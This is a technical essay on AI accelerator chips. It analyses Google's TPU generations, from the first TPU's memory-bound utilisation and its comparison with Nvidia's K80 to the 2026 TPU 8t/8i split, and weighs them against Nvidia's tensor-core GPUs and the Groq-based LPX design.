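The TPU achieved these results while using, on average, only 23% of its matrix unit's capacity for useful work. The two MLPs used 12.5% and 9.4%, the LSTMs 8.2% and 6.3%, and the CNNs 78.2% and 22.5%. The 23% average counts every network equally, although Google ran far more MLPs than CNNs. Weighting the three types by their share of the work, and treating the two networks of each type as equally common, lowers the average to about 12%.

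The roofline formula explains most of the loss. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that a network needs about 1,350 operations per byte of weights to reach the TPU's peak rate. The thresholds for the CPU and the K80 were only 13 and 9. These figures, like the study's other intensities, count a multiply-accumulate as one operation. The peak rate counts it as two, which would put the TPU's threshold at about 2,700 operations per byte (92 trillion operations per second ÷ 34 billion bytes per second).

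In a fully connected layer with 8-bit weights, the number of multiply-accumulates per byte of weights equals the batch size. An MLP would therefore need a batch of about 1,350 to keep the TPU fully busy, but MLP0 could use a batch of only 200 without exceeding its response-time limit. Memory bandwidth limited both MLPs and both LSTMs, which were four of the six networks and made up 90% of the work.

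Padding was a second problem for LSTM1. Some of its matrices measure 600 × 600, so each takes nine blocks of 256 × 256, and padding fills 39% of the cells in those blocks. LSTM1 reached 2.8 trillion operations a second, less than half of what the memory bandwidth would have allowed.

Even so, the TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations a second across the six networks, more than seven times the K80's peak. Its narrow multipliers were so small and cheap that Google could fit enough of them on the chip to outperform the K80 even with most of them idle.

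### The redesign with faster memory

Using their performance model of the TPU, Jouppi and colleagues estimated that four times the memory bandwidth would have made the chip about three times as fast on average. Four times the clock rate would have made CNNs run about twice as fast but barely sped up MLPs and LSTMs.

They then modelled replacing the TPU's ordinary DRAM with GDDR5, the graphics memory that the K80 used. This would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold and lowered the threshold from 1,350 multiply-accumulates per byte to 250. The chip would have been 2.6 times as fast by geometric mean and 3.9 times by weighted mean. Allowing for the time the host spends communicating with the TPU, which the new memory would not shorten, reduces these speedups to 1.9 and 3.2.

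The change would have added about 10% to the chip's area and 10 watts to its power. Performance per watt, counting the host's power, would have risen to between 25 and 41 times that of the K80. Google's engineers did not have time to design the memory interface.

No one built this version. The model predicted the real chip's cycle counts closely, but it treats the host more crudely. It leaves out the part of each application that runs on the CPU, which makes the estimate too optimistic. It also leaves out any tuning of the host's software that Google might have done for a faster chip, which has the opposite effect.

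### Was the comparison fair?

Nvidia did not design the K80 for neural networks. In *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, Nvidia's head of accelerated computing, Ian Buck, says that the K80's architecture, Kepler, dates from 2009 and was meant for scientific computing.

A year later, *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018), by four of the TPU study's authors, defended the choice of the K80. It points out that Nvidia made the K80 on the same 28-nanometre process as the TPU and announced it only six months before Google deployed the TPU. It adds that new GPUs took between 5 and 25 months to reach the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. This second argument is weaker, because the date a GPU reaches those clouds is a poor guide to when Google could have installed it. The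 K80 took 22 months to reach Amazon's cloud, yet Google had K80s in its own data centres well before that.

Number formats matter more. The K80 had no fast 8-bit arithmetic, so it ran every network in 32-bit floating point, while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google also ran the Haswell CPU in floating point, although that chip supports 8-bit integers. On the one network that Google converted, 8-bit arithmetic made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast. A similar gain on all six networks would have cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt, excluding the host's power, from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

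Google also turned off the K80's boost mode, which raises the clock from 560 to as much as 875 megahertz. A boost can last hundreds of milliseconds, so Google would have had to provide enough power and cooling for cards to run boosted all the time, which would have meant fewer cards per server. In a test on LSTM1, the boosted K80 ran 1.4 times as fast and drew 1.3 times the power. If every network gained as much, the TPU's average lead in speed would fall from 13.2 times to about 9.4, but the K80's performance per watt would hardly change.

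A K80 card has two chips, so comparing speed chip by chip also favours the TPU. The TPU is about 6.6 times as fast as a whole card by geometric mean and 7.7 times by weighted mean. The comparison of performance per watt already accounts for both chips because it uses complete servers.

The results also reflect one buyer's needs. Google needed memory with error checking and short response times, and it mostly ran MLPs. A company that mainly ran CNNs would have seen a bigger gain than the average, and one that mainly ran networks like LSTM1 would have seen none. The K80 was a realistic alternative for Google in 2015. The study is less useful as a test of how much a specialised design gains over a GPU, because it can't separate the effect of the TPU's architecture from that of its narrower numbers.

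### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied within a week of Google's announcement. His post of 10 April 2017 compared the TPU with the P40, an inference GPU that Nvidia had released in 2016 (Tyson, 2017, *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison*). Nvidia reported that the P40 ran inference at 26 times the K80's speed, and Google's figure for the TPU was 13 times, so the P40 appeared to be twice as fast as the TPU.

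The next table adds the P4, a smaller GPU from the same generation. The Next Platform estimated the P4's speed by assuming it would reach the same share of its peak as the P40.

| | TPU | P40 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference speed (K80 = 1) | 13 | 26 | about 12 (estimate) |
| Peak rate, 8-bit integers (trillion operations/s) | 92 | 47 | 22 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 34 | 346 | 192 |
| Rated power (W) | 75 | 250 | 75 |

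Journalists drew opposite conclusions from Nvidia's figures. De Maesschalck (2017) reported in *NVIDIA CEO responds to Google TPU performance claims* that the TPU was still almost twice as fast. That fits the chips' peak rates but not the speeds they delivered. On Nvidia's figures for delivered speed, the P40 does about 60% as much work per watt of rated power as the TPU, and the P4 roughly matches the TPU.

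Nvidia's claim of a twofold lead is flawed, though, because it seems to compare results from different types of network. Its figure for the P40, 26 times the speed of the K80, comes from a single CNN, GoogLeNet, with a time limit of 10 milliseconds. Its figure for the TPU, 13 times, matches Google's average over six networks, most of which were not CNNs. On its two CNNs, Google measured the TPU at 25.4 and 26.3 times the K80, which would make the TPU and the P40 about equally fast on this type of network. The P40 would then do only about 30% as much work per watt. This comparison is also rough, since the two companies used different networks and time limits and may have set up the K80 differently.

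The Next Platform also converted the ratios into 280,000 inferences a second for the TPU and 560,000 for the P40, but 280,000 is Google's result for MLP0, not GoogLeNet. Inferences per second depend heavily on the size of the network. The same TPU ran 360,000 a second on MLP1 and only 4,700 on CNN1.

Nvidia's figures do show how quickly a GPU could catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* attributes the gain over the K80 to 8-bit arithmetic, a newer 16-nanometre process, changes to the architecture and better software. The P40's peak rate is about four times as high with 8-bit integers as with 32-bit floating point, so number format alone could account for much of the TPU's original lead. Nvidia had made its GPU more specialised. TOP500's *NVIDIA Bolsters Deep Learning Portfolio with New Pascal GPUs* reported that the P4 and P40 gave up support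 for 64-bit floating point, which scientific computing often needs, in favour of 8-bit integers. The P40 could still train networks, which the first TPU could not.

Google's engineers replied in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that a fair test of a newer GPU would need a newer TPU as well. The P40 also did not check its internal memory for errors, so they could not use it in Google's data centres and never measured it on their own neural networks.

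The two companies did not settle which chip was cheaper. The Next Platform estimated street prices of about $4,700 for the P40 and $2,100 for the P4, while Tom's Hardware put the P40 at over $5,000. Buck argued that a given amount of performance should cost far less on a GPU than on a TPU, but Google had not published the cost of its chip, so outsiders could not check his claim.

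## How much generality did later TPUs give up, and how much did they take back?

Google's second TPU, which entered service in 2017, was more general than the first. The first could only run trained networks, and it used fixed circuits for the few common functions it supported besides matrix multiplication. The second could also train networks, and it replaced those circuits with a programmable unit. It still had no caches or branch prediction, and some kinds of program still run badly on TPUs. In 2026 Google went back to making separate chips for training and inference.

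### What training required

The first TPU's fixed circuits could apply ReLU and similar functions, or perform pooling, which shrinks an image by merging neighbouring values. Jouppi and colleagues wanted the chip to suit the networks of 2015 and later as well as those of 2013. This design was flexible enough as long as the chip did only inference.

Training is more demanding than inference. The backward pass, which works backwards from the error, requires the derivative of every function and multiplication by the transposed weights (the same grid with rows and columns swapped). The chip also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, and these can take up ten times as much memory as the weights. The weights change at every step, often by amounts too small for 8-bit integers to represent. One chip is also too slow, since a single TPU v2 would have taken between two and 16 months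 to train one of Google's production networks.

| | TPU v1 | TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work other than matrix multiplication | Fixed circuits for a few functions | Programmable vector unit |
| Source of instructions | Host CPU | Memory on the chip |
| Numbers multiplied | 8-bit integers | BF16 |
| Matrix units | One of 256 × 256 cells | Two of 128 × 128 cells |
| Main memory | Ordinary DRAM | HBM |
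| Direct links to other TPUs | None | Four |

BF16 also made programming easier. With FP16, programmers have to scale up the errors during training so that small values do not round to zero. BF16's wider range makes this unnecessary.

The additions took up chip area. The matrix unit filled 24% of the first TPU, but the two in the second filled only 8%, while its links to other chips took 13%. The matrix units' share later rose to 11%. These percentages overstate how much area flexibility took up, because the second TPU also had half as many multiply-accumulate cells as the first (32,768 against 65,536).

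The second TPU was also better at inference, the only job the first one could do. LSTM0, one of the six networks in Google's 2017 study, ran 5.6 times as fast at the same batch size, and its response time fell from 122 to 44 milliseconds. With larger batches, it ran 11 times as fast, with a response time of 58 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth had limited LSTM0 on the first TPU, so HBM probably explains more of this gain than the vector unit. The second and third TPUs did give up 8-bit integers. Engineers no longer had to quantize their networks for inference, but each weight took twice as much memory.

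Batch normalization shows why Google wanted a programmable unit. This technique rescales the values in a batch to a standard average and spread, and can make training up to 14 times as fast. It appeared early in 2015, when Google's engineers were already designing the second TPU. They found that its additions, multiplications and inverse square root required a lot of vector arithmetic, so they widened each vector unit from 128 numbers at a time to 1,024 and added an inverse square root instruction.

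The network between chips, by contrast, was highly specialised. Most traffic in training comes from one operation, all-reduce, which adds up the weight updates from all the chips and gives each chip the total. Google could therefore join 256 chips in a 16 × 16 grid, with opposite edges connected, and build the switching into the chips. The grid could carry 15.9 terabits a second between its two halves, compared with at most 6.4 for a 64-port InfiniBand switch of the kind used in CPU clusters.

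The third TPU put more resources back into matrix multiplication. It had four matrix units instead of two on a chip only 6% larger, because the engineers had learned to lay out the blocks more efficiently. Its peak rate was 2.7 times as high, while memory bandwidth rose only about 1.35 times. Six production networks ran 1.8 times as fast on average, so the extra matrix units were useful despite the smaller increase in bandwidth.

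### Networks change faster than chips

Google's figures for its TPU workloads show how quickly the mix of networks changed. Recurrent networks (RNNs) include LSTMs. Transformers, such as BERT, are networks built around attention.

| | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
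| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| CNNs | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | 0% | about 21% | 28% | up to 62% |

The last entry is the remainder after subtracting the other three types. The columns cover different phases of work and generations of chip, so the fairest comparison is between the two inference columns. LSTMs made up 29% of inference in 2016. By 2020 Google no longer listed them separately, but recurrent networks as a whole still made up 29%. The big changes were in MLPs, which fell from 61% to 25%, and BERT, which already accounted for 28% though Google had published it only in 2018. The sharp fall in recurrent networks appears only in the 2022 training figures.

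In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) writes that developing a new chip takes two to three years, and that the hardware is worth its cost only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore have to guess what people will be running five or six years later. Google started work on the second TPU in 2014 and put it into service in 2017, the year researchers published the Transformer, so the chip's designers could not have planned for that architecture.

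The second and third TPUs ran Transformers well anyway, because attention consists largely of matrix multiplications and dot products, and the vector unit could handle the rest. Google had specialised the chips for matrix multiplication, which remained central to neural networks even as their designs changed greatly. Designing a chip around the structure of an LSTM would have been much riskier.

### What still runs badly

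Padding wastes part of a systolic array whenever a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles as wide as the array. On the first TPU, for example, each of LSTM1's 600 × 600 matrices needs nine tiles but fills only 61% of them (360,000 of 589,824 places).

Google's engineers calculated that an array 512 cells wide would cover the matrix in four tiles, but only 34% of the 1,048,576 places in those tiles would hold real weights.

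| Array width | Tiles | Share of cells in use | Time per tile (microseconds) | Total time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25 | 88% | about 0.5 | about 12 |
| 256 | 9 | 61% | 2 | 18 |
| 512 | 4 | 34% | 8 | 32 |

The row for 128 applies the same arithmetic to the width Google chose for its second TPU. The larger array is slower because its time is spent loading weights. One 256-wide tile of 8-bit weights takes up 65,536 bytes, which the first TPU's memory delivers in 1.9 microseconds, and a 512-wide tile is four times as large. On these figures, padding wastes memory bandwidth as well as multipliers.

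Smaller arrays need more wiring for each cell, because the number of cells grows with an array's area while the wiring for inputs and outputs grows with its perimeter. Google simulated convolutional networks on three arrangements with the same total number of cells. A single 256 × 256 array used 22–30% of its capacity, and four 128 × 128 arrays used 37–48% in about the same chip area. Sixteen 64 × 64 arrays did only slightly better, at 38–52%, and took up more space. Trillium and Ironwood later returned to 256-wide arrays, even though these fit poorly with the narrow matrices in attention.

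Recommendation models pose a different problem, irregular memory access. They usually begin with embeddings, large tables with a row of numbers for each word, user or product. The model looks up a few scattered rows and does little arithmetic with them, so the matrix unit can't speed this up. The rows also depend on the user's request, so the compiler, the software that plans the chip's work in advance, can't determine which ones will be needed. Google ran six production networks on 1,024 third-generation TPUs, which would ideally be 1,024 times as fast as one. The two networks that relied on embeddings reached 14% and 40% of that speed, and the other four reached 96% to 99%.

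Google dealt with this by adding a second specialised processor, SparseCore. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), it handles embedding lookups and some of the communication between chips while the matrix unit does the arithmetic. This makes the chip as a whole more versatile, although the matrix unit is no more flexible.

Zeros inside the matrices are another source of waste, because multiplying by zero takes a cell as long as any other multiplication. Many networks contain a lot of zeros, partly because of ReLU. Jouppi and colleagues cite an experimental design, Cnvlutin, that skips multiplications when the input is zero, which happened 44% of the time. Skipping them all without overhead would make a chip about 1.8 times as fast, but Cnvlutin was 1.4 times as fast. Another method removed about nine-tenths of a network's weights. The first TPU supported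 neither method because the schedule was too tight. Such support is also hard to add to a systolic array, where every cell has to pass on its data at every tick, so a cell that skips a multiplication can't simply move ahead.

Programs also cause trouble when the amount of padding or the number of steps in a loop varies with the input. *TPU Deep Dive*, an online explainer, notes that JAX, Google's library for writing neural networks, handles such programs poorly. The compiler has to fix both numbers before the program runs. A program compiled for sentences of 128 words therefore wastes 45% of its positions on padding when it receives a sentence of 70. Attention makes the problem harder because its matrices grow with the length of the text.

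### The hardware lottery

If a new kind of network runs badly on the chips that researchers have, they may give up on it before they find out how good it is. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main historical example. Researchers had most of the methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication. Deep networks gained wide acceptance only about three decades later, after researchers had started using GPUs. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

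This history also supports the case for general hardware. GPUs could be used for neural networks because they were flexible enough for a job their designers hadn't planned for. Hooker worries that specialised chips make such unplanned uses less likely, because they make work outside the mainstream more expensive.

According to *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019), accelerators run fastest with large, heavily optimised routines, called kernels, that each perform one standard operation. Programming tools encourage people to build networks out of those operations. A researcher who invents a different operation has no fast kernel for it, and the paper argues that the poor performance is enough to put many people off.

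Their example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better than CNNs do. Capsule networks include unusual steps, such as "routing by agreement", in which agreement among groups of neurons determines where their outputs go. According to Hooker, these steps run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

The example is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a better idea lost. Capsule networks might have failed on any hardware, and Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different chips. Capsule networks also ran badly on GPUs, so the problem is not specific to TPUs.

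Matrix hardware has turned out to be a safe bet. Hooker herself called matrix multiplication "a safe target" in 2020 because so many commercial systems already depended on it, and Transformers have since made it safer. Google's workload went from mostly MLPs to a large share of Transformers within six years, yet matrix multiplication remained the main operation throughout, which is strong evidence for a company deciding whether to build a chip.

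The success of Transformers is weak evidence that research has taken the best path, because we would also expect it if Hooker is right. Transformers replaced recurrent networks partly because they suit parallel hardware. A recurrent network has to read a sentence in order, while a Transformer can process all the words at once during training. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it word by word. Text diffusion is not an ideal example, because its models also consist largely of matrix multiplications. A method that used few of them would be at a much greater disadvantage.

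Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, to give manufacturers a reason to build them. Batch normalization did change the second TPU, but unlike an unproven idea, it was already so popular that Google's engineers considered it essential.

### Separate chips for training and inference

In April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google had to decide several years ahead. It expected demand for inference to grow as customers put more models into service. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, strengthened the case for a separate inference chip because small delays in each call add up.

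Training uses large batches, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads, while answering users depends more on memory bandwidth. TPU 8t, the training chip, has about 25% more peak 4-bit arithmetic than TPU 8i, the chip for answering users, which has about 32% more memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, TPU 8t needs about 1,930 operations per byte to reach its peak, and TPU 8i needs about 1,170.

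TPU 8i also has three times as much on-chip memory. Google sized this memory for the KV cache, which stores results for the earlier words of a text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new word.

The chips also need different networks. Many current language models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Those sub-networks can be on any chip, so the longest route between two chips matters. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate this route for 1,024 chips in a three-dimensional grid of 8 × 8 × 16 with opposite sides joined. A message never travels more than halfway around in any direction, so the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which cuts this to seven. TPU 8t keeps the grid, because chips in training communicate mostly with their neighbours.

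TPU 8i is more specialised in some respects. It replaces the SparseCores with a unit that combines results from different cores, which speeds up language models but presumably makes the chip worse at recommendation models with large embedding tables.

In other respects the chips are as general as before. Both can do training and inference, and they run the same software. They have the same basic combination of matrix and vector units, though Google gave TPU 8t a better-balanced vector unit so that other steps delay the matrix unit less often. The chips differ mainly in how much memory, communication and arithmetic they provide, and much less in which operations they can perform. They therefore give up less flexibility than the first TPU, which could not train models.

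Google's figures compare each new chip with Ironwood, from the previous generation, not with a single new chip designed for both jobs, so they don't show how much the split itself helped. Google has also moved away from a split before. Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) points out that Google made separate v5e and v5p chips in the fifth generation, then largely followed a single design for Trillium and Ironwood.

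The two versions Google added in November 2026 mostly change the hardware around the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package for work with long inputs, and TPU 8tx replaces Google's Arm host processors with AMD's EPYC. TPU 8tx is also meant for inference, so the "t" in the name no longer means that a chip is only for training.

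## Is a GPU with tensor cores still a general-purpose chip?

Nvidia's current GPUs are still general-purpose chips in the sense that they can run almost any program that divides into parallel steps, but far fewer programs can use their full speed. On the newest one, Rubin, tensor cores provide more than 99% of the peak arithmetic rate, and only programs that multiply matrices in low precision can use them. In 2026 Nvidia began selling a separate chip for one part of inference, based on technology from the company Groq.

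### What a tensor core does

A tensor core performs one calculation:

**D = A × B + C**

Tensor cores multiply A by B and add C, where A and B are small blocks, or tiles, of larger matrices and C is the running sum. A GPU program consists of thousands of threads, each with its own registers. On Volta, the 2017 design that introduced tensor cores, eight threads share each tile. Patel and Chen (2025) describe the steps in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*. The threads copy pieces of the three matrices into their registers from shared memory, a small on-chip memory that software controls. One instruction then makes the tensor cores read those registers, do the calculation and write the result back. That result becomes C for the next instruction.

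Each Volta instruction multiplies an 8 × 4 tile by a 4 × 8 tile, which takes 256 multiply-accumulates. A layer with 1,024 inputs needs 256 such instructions for every 8 × 8 block of outputs.

Nvidia added tensor cores to Volta only a few months before it finished the design. It has since enlarged them and changed how data reaches them.

| Architecture | Threads per operation | Example 16-bit tile (rows × columns × depth) | Multiply-accumulates per tile | Inputs come from | Results stay in | New formats |
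|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (2017) | 8 | 8 × 8 × 4 | 256 | Registers | Registers | FP16 |
| Ampere (2020) | 32 | 16 × 8 × 16 | 2,048 | Registers | Registers | BF16, 64-bit |
| Hopper (2022) | 128 | 64 × 256 × 16 | 262,144 | Mainly shared memory | Registers | 8-bit floating point |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1 | Two processors can share a tile | – | Shared memory, Tensor Memory | Tensor Memory | 6-bit and 4-bit floating point |

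Nvidia enlarged the tiles because doubling the sides of two matrices means eight times as much arithmetic but only four times as much data. The H100 has fewer tensor cores than the V100, 528 compared with 640, but each is bigger and performs eight times as many multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. As with the TPU's large arrays, small matrices leave part of a big tile unused.

Registers became the bottleneck because they had to hold the matrices and also serve the rest of the program. On Volta, data from main memory passed through registers on the way to shared memory. Ampere removed that step, and Hopper let tensor cores read their inputs directly from shared memory. Blackwell added 256 kilobytes of Tensor Memory per processor, as much as the processor has in registers, and only matrix operations use it. A single thread now starts the operation, and the tensor core can hold one matrix in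 place while others pass through. This is close to how a TPU works, with software-controlled memory and weights held in place.

Rubin, which followed in 2026, doubles the depth of the tiles for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so a long sum takes half as many rounds. It can also store each weight in about 3 bits. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that each weight becomes a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share one table. The table takes 64 bits, so each weight takes 3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits.

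Nvidia has dropped number formats as well as adding them. Its 2018 GPUs could multiply 4-bit integers, but researchers took another four years to find good ways of running language models with them. By then Nvidia had left the format out of Hopper's main matrix instruction. Rubin's peak for 8-bit integers, the format the first TPU used, is 250 trillion operations a second according to Tom's Hardware. That is about an eighth of the H100's peak, so networks converted to 8-bit integers could run more slowly on Rubin than on the H100.

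### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Dally traces Nvidia's peak inference rate over about ten years.

| GPU | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | 32-bit arithmetic only |
| M40 | 6.84 | – |
| P100 | 21.2 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| V100 | 125 | Tensor cores |
| RTX 8000 | 261 | 8-bit integers in tensor cores |
| A100 | 1,248 | Sparsity |
| H100 | 4,000 | 8-bit floating point |

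He attributes a total gain of 1,000-fold to number formats (about 16-fold), complex instructions (12.5), manufacturing (2.5) and sparsity (2). Number formats and complex instructions together account for a factor of 200, and Google used both in the first TPU.

The factor for sparsity is doubtful. The A100 and H100 can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but engineers first have to set those weights to zero without making the network less accurate. Patel and Chen report that most AI laboratories don't use the feature. Without this factor, the gain is about 500-fold. Rubin applies the same pattern to intermediate results while a model runs, which avoids retraining, but Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no data on accuracy.

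Programs that need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gained far less. The H100 performs 67 trillion such operations a second outside its tensor cores, only 17 times as many as the K20X.

Rubin continues the trend. The figures below are for one GPU, without sparsity, and come from NVIDIA.

| Arithmetic | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|
| 4-bit floating point, tensor cores | 35,000 |
| 8-bit floating point, tensor cores | 17,500 |
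| 16-bit floating point, tensor cores | 4,000 |
| 32-bit floating point, ordinary units | 130 |
| 64-bit floating point, ordinary units | 33 |

Without tensor cores, the chip is limited to its ordinary units' 130 trillion operations a second, or 0.4% of the 4-bit peak. That gap reflects both the matrix hardware and the lower precision of 4-bit numbers. When both kinds of unit use 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's tensor cores reach 989 trillion operations a second and its ordinary units 134 trillion, so 86% of the peak depends on the tensor cores.

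Real programs gain less than the peak rates suggest, because tensor cores speed up only part of the work. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole program:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time not accelerated + share accelerated ÷ its speedup)**

If matrix multiplication takes 80% of a program's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole program runs 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 3.3 times as fast. Hanindhito and John, in *Accelerating ML Workloads using GPU Tensor Cores*, measured training on the A100 and H100. Tensor cores made training convolutional networks 2.42 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, but the best result for graph networks, which learn from data such as links between people, was 1.03 times. The graph networks did about a tenth as many operations per byte of data moved to or from memory, so faster arithmetic helped them little.

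Even language models need the ordinary units. Attention includes a step called softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Softmax requires exponentials, which tensor cores can't compute. NVIDIA reports that Rubin computes 16-bit exponentials at four times Blackwell's rate per processor, because softmax would otherwise hold back the faster tensor cores.

### Is anything left for a dedicated chip to save?

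Dally's overhead figures suggest that a dedicated chip could save at most about a fifth of the energy of a tensor-core instruction. That estimate assumes 4 × 4 matrices. Newer instructions do far more work each, so the saving from removing this overhead is probably smaller now.

But the figure leaves out most of the work around the instruction. A GPU also has to calculate addresses, load data into shared memory, write sums back to registers and use scheduling hardware to choose among waiting threads. Dally's 30 pJ excludes the energy used to move data through the memories beyond the registers, and it is the same for all four instructions in the comparison, although a matrix instruction fetches many more numbers than a single multiply-add.

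Chip area is a separate cost, because a buyer pays for circuits even when they are idle. *SIMD2* (Zhang, Tsai and Tseng, 2022) gives area estimates for the RTX 3080, a gaming GPU from 2020, which imply that the matrix units fill about 15% of each processor and 7% of the whole chip. The matrix units in Google's second TPU filled a similar share of the chip, 8%. Both chips need a lot of space for memory and connections, so the matrix units' share of the area is a poor measure of how much generality adds to a chip's cost.

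The best measured evidence comes from *Virgo* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tests how much energy a GPU saves when its matrix hardware is moved out of the cores. In a normal GPU, each core has its own matrix unit and feeds it instructions. Virgo replaces these units with one larger systolic array shared by a cluster of cores. The array reads its inputs from shared memory and keeps the running sums in its own memory, so a core only has to start the operation and can then do other work.

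The researchers compared Virgo with three designs modelled on Volta, Ampere and Hopper. All four designs had the same number of multipliers and used an open-source GPU core instead of Nvidia's. They laid out the circuits for a 16-nanometre process and simulated them, but did not manufacture a chip. The table gives results for multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices.

| Design | Tile | Multipliers in use | Power saved by Virgo | Energy saved by Virgo |
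|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta-style | 8 × 8 × 16 | 30.3% | – | – |
| Ampere-style | 8 × 8 × 16 | 52.3% | 67.3% | 80.3% |
| Hopper-style | 16 × 16 × 32 | 77.0% | 24.2% | 32.5% |
| Virgo | 128 × 64 × 128 | 86.5% | – | – |

Virgo saved more energy than power because it also finished sooner. The matrix units used similar amounts of energy in all the designs, and most of the saving came from the cores. Virgo executed 8% as many instructions as the Hopper-style design and 0.5% as many as the Volta-style one. Sharing one array also reduced repeated reads. For a smaller multiplication, Virgo read 2.25 megabytes from shared memory, compared with 4 megabytes for the Hopper-style design.

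The 32.5% saving over the Hopper-style design is well above the maximum of one-fifth implied by Dally's figures, but it probably overstates what Nvidia could still save. The Hopper-style tile takes 8,192 multiply-accumulates, while the real Hopper's largest takes 262,144, so the modelled design needs more instructions for the same work. The test also didn't include a Blackwell-style design, and Blackwell already keeps its sums outside the registers and lets one thread start an operation.

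Kim and colleagues also subtracted each design's idle power, because their open-source core wasted a lot of it. This makes the comparison between matrix units fairer, but it leaves out the idle power that general-purpose hardware adds. The results also don't cover the energy used by external memory.

Virgo is a GPU that keeps its ordinary cores, and its circuits take up only 3% more area than the Hopper-style design. The study therefore shows that a GPU can use less energy than the Hopper-style design without the need for a separate chip. Virgo is somewhat less flexible, though, because its larger tile suits small matrices less well.

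### What the GPU keeps, and who uses it

The H100 has 16,896 ordinary 32-bit arithmetic units, divided among 132 processors that schedule their own threads. In a TPU, one control core directs about 2,000 general arithmetic units. The GPU also has caches, 64-bit arithmetic and hardware for graphics and video.

Scientific simulation is the main use for 64-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Nvidia promotes a four-GPU version of Rubin for this work. But Rubin performs 33 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second, which is no improvement on the H100, while its 8-bit floating-point rate is almost nine times as high. Wccftech lists 200 trillion operations a second for 64-bit matrix multiplication, so scientists who can express their problem in matrices get much higher speeds.

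Nvidia's data-centre GPUs still have texture caches, part of the hardware that graphics programs use to fetch and blend pieces of images. Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming GPUs have used tensor cores for graphics too, running neural networks that improve the picture.

New algorithms benefit most from general-purpose hardware. Zhang and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of towns. For each pair, the program adds the distances to and from every possible stop and keeps the smallest total. The loops are the same as in matrix multiplication, but with addition in place of multiplication and a minimum in place of the sum. Tensor cores can't take a minimum, so the GPU has to use its ordinary units.

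The researchers designed a matrix unit that could also handle this and seven similar operations. In emulation, eight applications ran about seven to eight times as fast on average, and the design increased chip area by 5%. GPUs can therefore run such algorithms, but much more slowly than they run the same amount of arithmetic in a neural network. A TPU can also run them on its vector unit, so the GPU's advantage is that it has more general hardware and gives programmers more control over it.

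Tensor cores have made even the GPU harder to program. Ibarra and colleagues report that Hopper's matrix routines did not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Blackwell's routines run on Rubin but need further work to reach full speed.

### Nvidia's claim of versatility, and its own specialised chip

Nvidia argued against specialised chips (ASICs) in a post on X on 25 November 2025. It claimed to offer "greater performance, versatility, and fungibility than ASICs", as Tom's Hardware reported, and called its platform the only one that runs every AI model. Fungibility means that an owner can move the same GPUs from one job to another. Fortune (2025) placed the post in the context of Google's Gemini 3, a leading model trained entirely on TPUs, and of news that Meta might put TPUs in its own data centres.

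The claim that GPUs are more versatile is well founded if it covers simulation, graphics and unusual algorithms. That versatility matters less to a company that only trains and runs language models, as Gemini 3 shows. Whether GPUs also perform better depends on the task, and Nvidia soon paid another company for a more specialised design for one such task.

In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal with Groq, whose founder had worked on the first TPU. 3DTested puts the deal at $20 billion. Nvidia unveiled its version of Groq's technology, Groq 3 LPX, in March 2026 and had it in full production by August. It named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it. StorageReview calls the deal an acquisition, but Groq still operates under its own name and announced in August that it was deploying Groq 3 LPX.

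An LPX rack contains 256 language processing units (LPUs), chips that Groq designed for inference, not training. NVIDIA explains that the compiler assigns every calculation and data transfer to a specific clock cycle before the program starts. Because this schedule fixes when data will arrive, chips don't have to request it or compete for a connection. The LPU keeps weights in on-chip memory, whereas the first TPU had to wait for them from DRAM.

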